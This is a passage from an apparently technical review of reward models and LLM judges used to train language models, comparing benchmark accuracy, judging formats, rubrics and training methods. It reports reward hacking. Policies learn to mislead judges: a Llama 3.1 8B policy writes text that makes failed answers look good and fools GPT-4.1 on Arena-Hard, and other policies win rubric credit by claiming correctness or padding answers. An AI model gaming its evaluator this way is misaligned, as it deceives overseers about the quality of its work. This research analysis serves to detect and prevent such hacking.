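Training adds a second problem, because it changes how common each kind of answer is. If the judge gives one answer in a GRPO group of eight a 10 and the others a 7, that answer's advantage is +2.65, the largest possible for a group that size. The policy then produces more answers like it. Once half of the policy's answers cite invented studies, the judge is right on only half of them, although neither the judge nor its benchmark score has changed. Training can also find much rarer errors than best-of-N can. A run with eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts produces 800,000 answers, so a kind of answer that occurs once in 10,000 would appear about 80 times, even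 before training made it more common.

The rise and fall also occurs with real reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows it for best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports it on programming tasks, where many reward models picked worse programs as the number of candidates grew towards 32.

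### Good at selecting, poor at training

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces. Malik and colleagues found with RewardBench 2 that this gap is small for best-of-N and much larger for reinforcement learning. The table groups their 17 training runs by the reward model's origin. The policy was an early checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It scored 54.1 before reinforcement learning.

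| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tülu, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built from Tülu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately poor ones, built from Tülu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

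The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and selected the best answers, but as a group they hardly improved the policy. Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and the trained policy's performance, calculated from the published scores, is 0.72. Without the three deliberately poor models, it is −0.72. The benchmark can therefore identify a bad reward model, but among the other models in this experiment, higher benchmark scores tended to go with worse policies.

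Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Lineage here is narrower than model family. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages, even though they share a base model and differ only in their later training. Lineage mattered for training but not for best-of-N selection, plausibly because selection leaves the policy unchanged, while training moves it towards answers that the reward model may never have seen. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of using the finished model. All 17 reward models in the study were trained scalar models, so the finding may not hold for prompted judges.

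*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports the advice to test a reward model close to its intended use. Reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much the policies improved, while their accuracy on prompts from the training data predicted that improvement substantially better.

### Checking against human votes

Malik's team scored the trained policies on standard tests, whereas Frick and colleagues used human votes. They had nine popular reward models each score 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the chosen example, and a randomly picked answer became the rejected one. The researchers then trained one copy of Llama by DPO on each reward model's examples and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

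The best copy had a rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model, so it would win about 55% of their comparisons. Four of the nine copies scored below the untrained model, by margins small enough to be due to chance. One of the four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine reward models.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with these ratings, but the researchers had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation less reliable. Their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), measures how often a reward model agrees with human votes and how often it prefers answers that a program has verified. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.77. With nine data points, this result is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the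 researchers compared many measures before reporting the best ones.

A reward model's performance on its weakest subjects predicted the human ratings better than its average performance did. This fits the thought experiment, because a policy needs only one kind of overrated answer to exploit. Frick and colleagues suggest the same explanation, though DPO on a fixed set of answers gives the policy less opportunity to find such weaknesses than GRPO does.

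PPE did not solve the problem of lineage. When Malik and colleagues ran it on their own 17 reward models, the three Llama-based ones scored highest on its correctness tests but worked poorly for training the Tülu policy.

### A checker with 83% agreement

Some judges only decide whether an answer matches a reference, which should leave less room for over-optimisation. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on problems whose answers are equations, matrices or other expressions with many equivalent forms. Three checkers supplied the rewards: the rule-based program math-verify, a small model trained to check answers, and the general-purpose model GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers repeated the experiment on competition problems, most of which have short numerical answers. The policy's average score was 13.3 before training.

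| Checker | Agreement with human labels | Policy after complex answers | Policy after short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 6.0% | 16.3 | 28.7 |
| Small trained checker | 82.7% | 9.5 | 29.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 31.8 | 30.5 |

The choice of checker made little difference on short answers. On complex ones, the small checker left the policy worse than before training, even though that checker agreed with people in more than four cases out of five. Math-verify agreed with people much less often but did less harm. Its agreement was low because the 168 test cases were all ones on which it and the model o3 disagreed, and o3 was usually right. The checkers' ranking on those cases was therefore a poor guide to how they would treat the answers the policy produced during training.

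### Training against judges that reason

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of judges used in training. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as a reference judge and treated its scores, from 0 to 9, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate those scores, then used these models as judges to train policies. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from the reference judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. During policy training, the researchers could track both the small judge's score, which supplied the reward, and the reference judge's score, which the policy never received.

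On a fixed set of answers, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the reference judge about equally well. A 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4B judge with reasoning scored 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement.

The policies trained with judges that did not reason over-optimised in the usual way. Most eventually got the highest possible score from their own judge, while the reference judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy did not prevent it. Giving the 14B judge a list of criteria for each prompt raised its agreement to 89.7, but the policy still over-optimised.

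With the reasoning judges, both scores rose together, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. By the experiment's own measure this was a success, because the reference judge was supposed to represent true quality.

A Llama 3.1 8B policy learned to mislead judges, so its measured quality rose even as its answers became much worse. When researchers read the answers, they found more than 100 in which the policy had failed to do what the user asked and had produced text that made the failure look like a good answer. A separate reference judge should have exposed the problem, but it had the same weakness as the judge used in training and gave these answers high scores, even after repeated changes to its prompt.

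The policy also misled GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the experiment. GPT-4.1 compared answers in pairs for Arena-Hard, a popular chatbot test. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, just behind OpenAI's o3 and ahead of Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on the harder prompts. Text inserted to influence a judge can raise an answer's score without improving the answer, so a developer should have people read a sample of the highest-scoring answers.

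Reasoning alone did not have this effect. Liu and colleagues also trained a 4B reasoning judge by reinforcement learning only, without the reference judge's reasoning as an example. Its agreement on the fixed set was 85.1, within one point of the judge trained with those examples, but the policies trained against it over-optimised in the ordinary way and got low scores from the reference judge. One possible explanation is that copying the reference judge's reasoning also copied its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to mislead the small judge could mislead the reference judge too.

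### Whether pairwise judging is to blame

*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why judges that score well on benchmarks disappoint in training. One is that most trained judges compare answers in pairs, which makes GRPO slow. The other is that judges often make up their criteria while looking at the answer. A judge might then grade one explanation of why the sky is blue on its physics and another on its vivid language, and the two scores would not be comparable.

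Their pointwise judge, CE-RM-4B, first writes criteria from the instruction alone, then scores every answer against the same list, from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. In a preliminary test with the much larger Qwen3-Max, this procedure raised accuracy over ordinary rating by 0.6 points on a benchmark with two answers per prompt, 3.1 points on RewardBench 2, which has four, and 3.2 points on one with six. Shared criteria should matter more when there are more answers to score consistently, though the three benchmarks also differ in other ways.

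The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B by GRPO for 250 steps, with eight answers per prompt, and measured the results on two versions of Arena-Hard.

| Source of reward | Version 1 | Version 2, hard prompts | Version 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger-1 32B | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Similar judge without shared criteria | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
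| CE-RM-4B | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

The comparison between the last two rows is good evidence for shared criteria, because the judges had similar training and differed mainly in when they wrote the criteria. It is not evidence about pairwise judging, since all three judges rated answers one at a time. Benchmark scores correctly predicted that CE-RM-4B, with an average of 77.4, would train a better policy than CompassJudger-1, with an average of 56.5.

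Another weakness is that success was measured with Arena-Hard, which uses language models as judges. CE-RM-4B's lead was largest in creative writing, where the misleading policy of Liu and colleagues also scored well. CE-RM-4B's policy may have really improved, but a higher Arena-Hard score can't establish that without human evaluation.

Liu and colleagues provide a more direct test of whether pairwise judging is to blame, because they also trained policies with pairwise judges. The same problems appeared as with ratings. A pairwise judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of pairs and led to severe over-optimisation. One with reasoning agreed on 94.8% and produced a policy that again learned to mislead judges, this time scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

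### Ratings, win rates and tournament points

The formats still differ in how well they guide a policy before over-optimisation sets in. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared them by training a 7B Qwen model to write research reports. The policy wrote eight reports for each prompt, and a 72B Qwen model judged them against criteria specific to that prompt. The runs differed only in how verdicts were turned into rewards.

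Some runs used ratings as rewards, and others used each report's win rate over all 28 pairs. The researchers' own method runs several knockout tournaments with shuffled pairings and gives a report one point for each round it wins. In a single tournament of eight, the winner gets three points, the runner-up two, two reports get one each, and the other four get none. Adding up the points from several tournaments separates reports that would otherwise tie. The method then rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1, which fixes their weight against a second reward for correct formatting. If the points were the only reward, GRPO would cancel the rescaling.

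The table shows the results after one pass through the training data. The policy scored 32.1 before training.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings (average of five methods) | 8 | 11 hours | 39.0 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 89 hours | 46.3 |
| Points from three tournaments | 21 | 68 hours | 52.3 |

The rating methods varied widely around that average. The best scored 42.8, which was 3.5 points behind win rates, compared with 7.3 points for the average. After a second pass, a method that normalises the scores for each criterion separately before combining them reached 50.7, about the same as the 50.6 for win rates. The policy trained on a single overall rating fell from 38.6 after the first pass to 32.1 after the second, losing everything it had gained. Ratings can therefore compete with comparisons in training, but the result depends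 heavily on how the developer combines the ratings.

The advantage of tournaments is also uncertain. Three tournaments per prompt gave the best result after the first pass but the worst of the five settings after the second, at 47.8, while four tournaments rose from 46.3 to 55.0. These swings suggest that chance strongly affects the results. The same 72B model also judged the final test, so a policy that had learned its particular preferences would have scored well in both training and the test.

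When a policy has improved so much that nearly every answer to a prompt gets the top rating, the tied ratings halt training on that prompt, but win rates and ranks from comparisons still separate the answers. Yang and colleagues count this as an advantage of comparisons, and it is one if the answers still differ in quality. If the answers are all equally good, or all mislead the judge equally well, the policy keeps learning from differences that don't matter.

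Win rates also don't show whether the policy is improving. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate in a group is always one half, however good the policy is. Liu and colleagues so tracked progress by comparing their policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. Average ratings can show a trend, although in their experiments the trend was misleading.

Developers have not settled on one format. Liu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, mainly used expected scores from pointwise judges, because training with pairwise judges took about six times as long on the same hardware. Aggarwal's team, also largely from Meta, had a judge reason about several answers together and used its comparative verdicts as rewards. They found that a judge trained on the policy's own answers worked better than either one trained on other models' answers or a larger prompted judge, which fits Malik's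 finding about lineage. Both papers describe research experiments. For Tülu 3 8B, a released model, Ai2 used DPO on preference pairs that GPT-4o had labelled before training began.

### Revising the reward during training

A reward that works at the start of training may stop working as the policy's answers change. *EvoRS* found that a fixed judge's scores bunched together on a policy's later answers, so they separated those answers less well. To address this, it revises the reward every five training steps.

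A language model acting as a designer reads recent answers and their rewards and looks for problems, such as high scores for answers that don't do the task. It then proposes several changes to the reward. It can rewrite the criteria, replace a rating with a checklist or a penalty for a specific flaw, or change how the signals combine. The designer never scores answers itself. Instead, a program applies the current reward and each proposal to the same recent answers, and a proposal takes effect only if it corrects the diagnosed problem without spoiling the rewards for other answers.

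The researchers trained a 4B Qwen policy on creative writing and on roleplay. Three recent models from different companies judged the results, and a separate audit counted answers with known signs of reward hacking.

| Reward | Writing | Hacking, writing | Roleplay | Hacking, roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed criteria for the whole task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
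| Fixed criteria for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Revised every five steps | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

The fixed rewards raised quality in writing but nearly doubled the rate of hacking, and in roleplay they made the policy slightly worse. The revised reward improved quality by 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in roleplay, and it reduced hacking in both. It beat the better fixed reward by only half a point in writing, so the evidence for revising the reward comes mainly from roleplay and the audit.

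The gains came largely from changing the reward as the policy changed, and from being able to change the scoring method as well as the criteria. A policy trained from the beginning with the final reward, which had been through many rounds of repair, scored 56.3 in writing and 60.6 in roleplay, about the same as with ordinary fixed criteria. When the designer could change only the criteria, the policy scored 56.6 and 61.2.

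The method also worked when RewardAnything, the listwise judge trained to follow written principles, supplied the scores. An 8B policy scored 64.5 in roleplay before training, 65.7 after training with a revised reward, and 62.8 after training with fixed criteria. Using three judges for the final test makes it less likely that the policy had only learned one judge's preferences, though it would not reveal a weakness that all three share. The audit offers some protection because the researchers defined its categories before comparing the methods and hid them from the designer, but it can count only the kinds of hacking they thought to look for.

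## Judges trained to reason before the verdict

Researchers use the word "generative" for several ways of producing a reward. In one, a judge writes a critique of an answer and then gives a verdict. In another, a model does a different writing task, such as guessing the instruction from the answer, and a program turns the result into a reward without any verdict. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word for a pairwise judge that writes no reasoning, only the letter of the better answer.

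### The critique and the score

A judge that writes a critique c before its score s works in two steps, which *IRPM* expresses as a product of probabilities:

p(c, s | x, y) = p(c | x, y) × p(s | x, y, c)

The critique depends on the instruction x and the answer y. The score depends on x, y and the critique, so a poor critique can make the score wrong.

Suppose 70% of a judge's critiques of answer C point out that the oceans don't make the sky blue, and the judge then gives C a 3. The other 30% miss the error, and C gets an 8. The expected score is 4.5, but each run returns a 3 or an 8. As with other written explanations, the probabilities at the score position don't show this disagreement, so a developer has to sample several critiques to see it.

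To make useful critiques more common, developers train the judge with reinforcement learning, because preference datasets record which answer people preferred but contain no example critiques to copy. The judge writes several critiques of the same answers, and a program rewards those that end in the right verdict.

For a pairwise judge, the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the preference label and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the label is A and the judge compares A and B eight times, choosing A in six of them. GRPO gives those six critiques an advantage of +0.58 and the other two −1.73. The reward depends only on the final letter, so a critique that reaches A for a bad reason gets the same reward as a sound one.

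The same label is awkward to use for training a pointwise judge. It records that A is better than B, but the judge sees only A and gives it, for example, a 7. That score agrees with the label only if B gets a lower one in a separate call. Human scores for individual answers would solve the problem, but they cost more to collect than preferences.

*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a common workaround, which gives a reward of 1 if the preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one. The reward for a critique then depends partly on luck, because the other answer's score varies from one critique to the next. Suppose A is the preferred answer, and three critiques of B, the rejected one, give it scores of 5, 6 and 8. A critique that gives A a 7 is rewarded when compared with the first two but not the third.

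### DeepSeek-GRM

DeepSeek's reward model avoids this problem by scoring all the answers in one reply. It is a listwise judge that returns scores, since all the answers are in the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), however, call it pointwise in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* because each answer gets its own score from 1 to 10. An answer's position in the prompt can affect its score, so the researchers shuffle the answers before each run.

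The judge, DeepSeek-GRM, first writes principles, which are criteria suited to the particular instruction and answers, then writes critiques based on them, and finally gives scores. In an early experiment, the quality of the principles seemed to matter. On a difficult part of RewardBench, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own, and 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o that had led to correct verdicts. Selecting those principles required the answer key, which a judge working alone doesn't have, so 68.0% indicates what good principles could achieve.

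DeepSeek-GRM was trained from Gemma in two stages. The first used sample critiques that had ended in correct verdicts. The second used GRPO, with a reward of +1 if the judge scored the best answer above every other answer and −1 otherwise. A tie for first place earns −1, which discourages the judge from giving every answer the same score. The order of the remaining answers doesn't affect the reward, although it would matter if the scores were later used to train a policy by GRPO.

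After training, the judge can evaluate the same answers several times, with new principles each time, and a program adds up the scores. With eight runs, the lowest possible total is 8 and the highest is 80, so there are 73 possible totals instead of ten scores. Suppose the blue-sky answers A and B get these scores:

| Answer | Scores in eight runs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 7, 9, 8, 8, 9, 8 | 65 |
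| B | 8, 7, 8, 8, 7, 8, 8, 7 | 61 |

A and B tie in two runs, and B wins one, but the totals favour A. Averages would give the same ranking, so the benefit comes from the finer steps and from combining different critiques, not from the larger numbers.

Liu's team also trained a scalar model to predict whether each set of principles and critiques was correct, and discarded the lowest-rated half. The table compares the results with those of three competing models that the team built from the same Gemma model and trained on all the compatible data. RMB is another benchmark for reward models.

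| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, one answer | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Scalar, two answers | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| Pairwise judge | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
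| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With one run, DeepSeek-GRM leads the best rival by only 0.9 points on average, and that lead comes from RMB. Both scalar models recognised correct answers better than DeepSeek-GRM did, even when it used 32 runs and the filter. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of correct solutions, while a judge that writes a critique has to find the error explicitly. Giving DeepSeek-GRM a reference answer reduced this weakness.

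Summing eight runs also gained a developer only 0.7 points over a single run without random sampling, raising the average from 69.9 to 70.6. The gain over a single random run, which averaged 67.9, was 2.7 points. The filter added another 1.4 points.

The paper does not report training a policy with DeepSeek-GRM. According to the paper, the judge is much slower than a scalar model of the same size, which limits its use for training policies.

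### IRPM

*IRPM* puts each answer in its own prompt and accounts for chance variation in the scores by comparing groups of them. For each preference pair, the judge writes four critiques of the preferred answer and four of the rejected one, each ending in a score. A score for the preferred answer earns +1 if it is above the rejected answer's average, and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected answer earns +1 if it is below the preferred answer's average.

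Suppose people preferred answer A to answer B. A gets scores of 8, 7, 9 and 6, which average 7.5, and B gets 7, 5, 8 and 6, which average 6.5. A critique of A earns a reward if its score is above B's average, so only the critique that led to a 6 gets none. A critique of B earns a reward if its score is below A's average, so only the one that led to an 8 gets none. GRPO then compares the critiques of each answer with one another. Because each score is checked against an average, a critique no longer loses its reward because of one bad critique of the other answer. When people had marked one answer as much better, its scores had to beat the other answer's average by more than a point.

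The researchers also tried the Bradley–Terry probability as the reward, which caused training to collapse. A gap of 3 points between two scores gives a probability of 0.95 and a gap of 6 gives 0.998, so the judge could always get a slightly higher reward by widening the gap. GRPO magnified these small differences in reward, and the scores moved towards the ends of the scale. With the rule based on averages, a judge gains nothing from widening a gap that is already large enough.

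The next table compares judges trained on the same 21,000 preference pairs from the same model, Qwen3 32B.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Pairwise judge with reasoning | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

Both reasoning judges beat the scalar model by more than five points. Their average scores are close, but the pairwise judge has a clear lead on RM-Bench. Because RM-Bench tests resistance to attractive style, this lead suggests that training can teach a pairwise judge to ignore some of the distractions that mislead prompted judges. IRPM's lead on JudgeBench is about 12 of 350 pairs and could be due to chance.

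Writing critiques made IRPM more accurate. An 8B version trained to return only a score averaged 71.6 on the two benchmarks, compared with 74.0 for one that wrote critiques. In a check of 1,000 critiques by GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 95.9% were factually correct but only 86.0% supported the score that followed, so a developer can't assume that a critique explains the verdict.

When IRPM supplied the rewards for training Qwen2.5 7B, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%. Training with a popular scalar model or with RRM, a pairwise reasoning judge, gave lower accuracy. Averaging four IRPM scores per answer raised accuracy to 56.6%, which put IRPM ahead of RM-R1, another pairwise judge, for the same amount of computation. Without averaging, IRPM needs eight judge calls to score a group of eight answers, while RRM needed 32 comparisons. The other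 judges were trained on different data from IRPM, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

### Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization

Feng's team object instead that a reward of 1 for a correct verdict does not reflect how strongly the judge prefers one answer over the other. A scalar model trained by the Bradley–Terry method does learn from the strength of the preference. The team's method, Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO), extends that training to judges that reason.

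The judge writes a critique of one answer, after which a program asks whether the answer is good and reads the probability of "Yes". A preference dataset doesn't record any critique, so BTPO treats the critique as an unobserved variable and averages over the critiques that the judge might have written:

P(A beats B) = average P("Yes" for A) / [average P("Yes" for A) + average P("Yes" for B)]

Suppose two critiques of A lead to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and two critiques of B lead to 0.6 and 0.2. The averages are 0.7 and 0.4, so the judge gives A a 0.64 chance of being preferred. If people preferred A, training raises that probability. It makes the critique of A that led to 0.9 more likely relative to the one that led to 0.5, and the critique of B that led to 0.2 more likely relative to the one that led to 0.6.

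The size of each update is proportional to the probability the judge assigns to the wrong outcome, which is 0.36 here and would be 0.05 for a pair the judge already gets right with probability 0.95. This weighting may explain why BTPO stayed stable while IRPM's version of the Bradley–Terry reward collapsed, since the updates that widen a gap shrink as the gap grows. Removing the weight from a 3B judge lowered its accuracy from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics and from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness.

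GRAM limits the gap between two options in another way. During training, its label is 90% "A" and 10% "B" instead of entirely "A", a technique called label smoothing. Wang and colleagues show that this amounts to the Bradley–Terry penalty plus an extra term:

penalty = −ln P(A beats B) + 0.1 × (score of A − score of B)

The penalty is lowest when the gap is 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9. Widening the gap further makes the penalty larger.

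Feng and colleagues compared BTPO with four alternatives trained on the same preference pairs. The table shows accuracy for judges built from Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers recorded any accuracy below 50% as 50%, because such results usually came from failures to follow the output format.

| Training method | Helpful and harmless | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry | 67.9 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
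| GRAM, pairwise without reasoning | 68.7 | 50.2 | 81.0 |
| Pairwise with reasoning, reward of 1 | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| Pointwise with reasoning, reward of 1 | 59.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| BTPO | 70.4 | 60.1 | 87.6 |

BTPO beat the scalar model in all 12 combinations of task and starting model, sometimes by less than two points, while both methods with a reward of 1 lost to it in all 12. Those losses seem to contradict the results from IRPM, where a pairwise reasoning judge did much better than a scalar one. The starting models may explain the difference. Feng's team used models of 3B to 8B, gave them no sample critiques to learn from and limited their reasoning to 1,000 tokens, while the judges in the IRPM comparison came from a 32B model that could already reason at length.

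BTPO is the best supported of the three methods for small judges on preference tests, but no experiment has compared it with IRPM or DeepSeek-GRM on the same data. Feng's team did not train a policy with their judge, and only IRPM has evidence from training a policy.

Adding critiques from an untrained 3B model to a scalar model's input changed its accuracy by less than a point on each task, and the model did not match BTPO. The critiques seem to help only when the judge learns to write them and score from them at the same time.

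### Training on pairs and asking for comparisons

IRPM and BTPO both learn from pairs but rate one answer at a time, as an ordinary scalar reward model does. Training data and judging format are therefore separate choices, so evidence that pairs are good for training doesn't show that a judge should compare answers.

Developers sometimes have numerical ratings and still turn them into pairs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, worked out when this helps. They compared two ways of training a model on ratings of several answers to each prompt. One fits the ratings themselves, and the other fits the difference between the ratings of two answers to the same prompt. Their analysis assumes that each rating has two parts:

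rating = quality of the answer + shift for the prompt

If raters are generous with easy questions and strict with hard ones, and easy questions mostly get short answers, a model trained on the ratings may learn that short answers are better. If the raters give two answers to an easy question 9 and 7, and two answers to a hard one 5 and 3, the difference is 2 in both cases, so the raters' generosity doesn't affect a model trained on differences. Adding the same amount to every score for a question doesn't affect best-of-N or GRPO either.

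Training on differences is therefore better when these shifts are large and the model can't represent them properly. More data doesn't remove the resulting error from a model trained on ratings. Training on ratings can be better when the shifts are small and most answers to the same prompt are about equally good. The differences between such answers contain little information, but ratings still let the model compare a good answer to one prompt with a bad answer to another. In a simulation with no shift and few informative pairs, training on ratings gave better decisions in every run. Training on differences gave better decisions once the shift was large enough.

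Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on 1,000 real prompts with answers from Llama 3.2 3B, using each of three scalar reward models as the rater. Regret measures how far the chosen answer's rating falls below the best available rating. With at least 64 rated answers per training prompt, using differences gave lower regret for all three raters, and with 512 it reduced regret by 9.7% to 24.0%. Few preference datasets have close to 64 answers per prompt. The theory covers numerical ratings and squared errors, but not Bradley–Terry training on preference labels, which they leave as an open question.

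### Rubrics and checklists

A judge can also reason in a more fixed way, by checking an answer against a list. A rubric divides one verdict into several smaller ones, each with a weight, and a program adds up the results:

reward = total weight of the items that the answer satisfies / total weight of all items

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for mistakes to avoid. A rubric for the blue-sky prompt could have three items.

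| Item | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that air scatters blue light more | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is two sentences long | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Doesn't attribute the color to the oceans | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The rewards show why B is worse than A, which a single score would not. But D, a paragraph about red sunsets, beats C because it gets credit for avoiding a mistake about blue skies. Adding an optional item for addressing the question would put C ahead, 0.34 to 0.31. A rubric can therefore rank answers wrongly even if the judge checks every item correctly.

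Gunjal's team trained Qwen2.5 7B by GRPO on medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the trained model on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, which evaluates health conversations using rubrics written by physicians. In the three rubric runs below, the judge used the rubric to produce one overall rating. This worked better in their main experiments than adding up the rubric's weights.

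| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and a rubric written from the reference helped more than either. The often-quoted advantage of rubrics over plain ratings therefore depends partly on the reference. Rubrics written for each prompt also worked better than one generic list for every prompt. Small judges benefited most from rubrics, probably because checking a stated requirement is easier than deciding what a good answer needs.

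HealthBench awards points for satisfying rubric items, so it may favour policies trained with rubrics. Training with rubrics also improved results on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, but the relative gain was smaller, at up to 7%.

### Ties, biases and optimisation

Coarse scores, which produce ties, are the weakness that the new methods address best. The 32B IRPM judge gave two answers the same score in 8.2% of cases with one run, 2.3% with two and 0.47% with eight. With eight runs, its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 81.4%. If ties counted as errors, breaking them at random would account for nearly all of this gain, so the extra runs may have improved the judge's reasoning very little. BTPO largely avoids ties by using a probability as the score.

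Answers scored with a rubric can start to tie again as the policy improves. In one run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers got full credit in 41.2% of groups late in training, so the rubric scores no longer provided a training signal on those prompts. The judge also gave answers credit just for saying they were correct.

Like all pointwise raters, IRPM and BTPO avoid position bias and cycles. But none of the three training methods specifically targets length bias or self-preference. The reward depends on whether the verdict matches a preference label, so if the labellers favoured long answers, the judge learns to favour them too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a rubric judge's score as including such biases.

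Policies can exploit judges that check rubrics, as they can other reasoning judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions. Every 25 training steps, they counted the rubric items that the policy's judge newly marked as satisfied but that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

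The rejected share in medicine rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part requirement. Gunjal's experiments also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so a stronger judge might have produced better policies there.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. If training works, the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, and the two probabilities move closer together. With the weak judge, the probabilities stopped converging partway through training, around the time the three stronger models' scores peaked, while the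 weak judge's scores kept rising.

A stronger judge did not solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content.

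*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in medical consultations. Two judges without a rubric, from different model families, preferred the untrained model's answers. One preferred them in about two thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all.

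## Inferring the instruction from the response

Wang and colleagues introduced FLIP in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*. A small language model receives an answer without its instruction and infers what the instruction was. A program then compares the inferred instruction with the real one, and a closer match earns a higher reward. The model therefore doesn't have to evaluate the answer, as judges that reason or follow a rubric still do. The researchers designed FLIP for models of up to 8B parameters, which take little compute to run but often judge badly.

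### From an answer to a score

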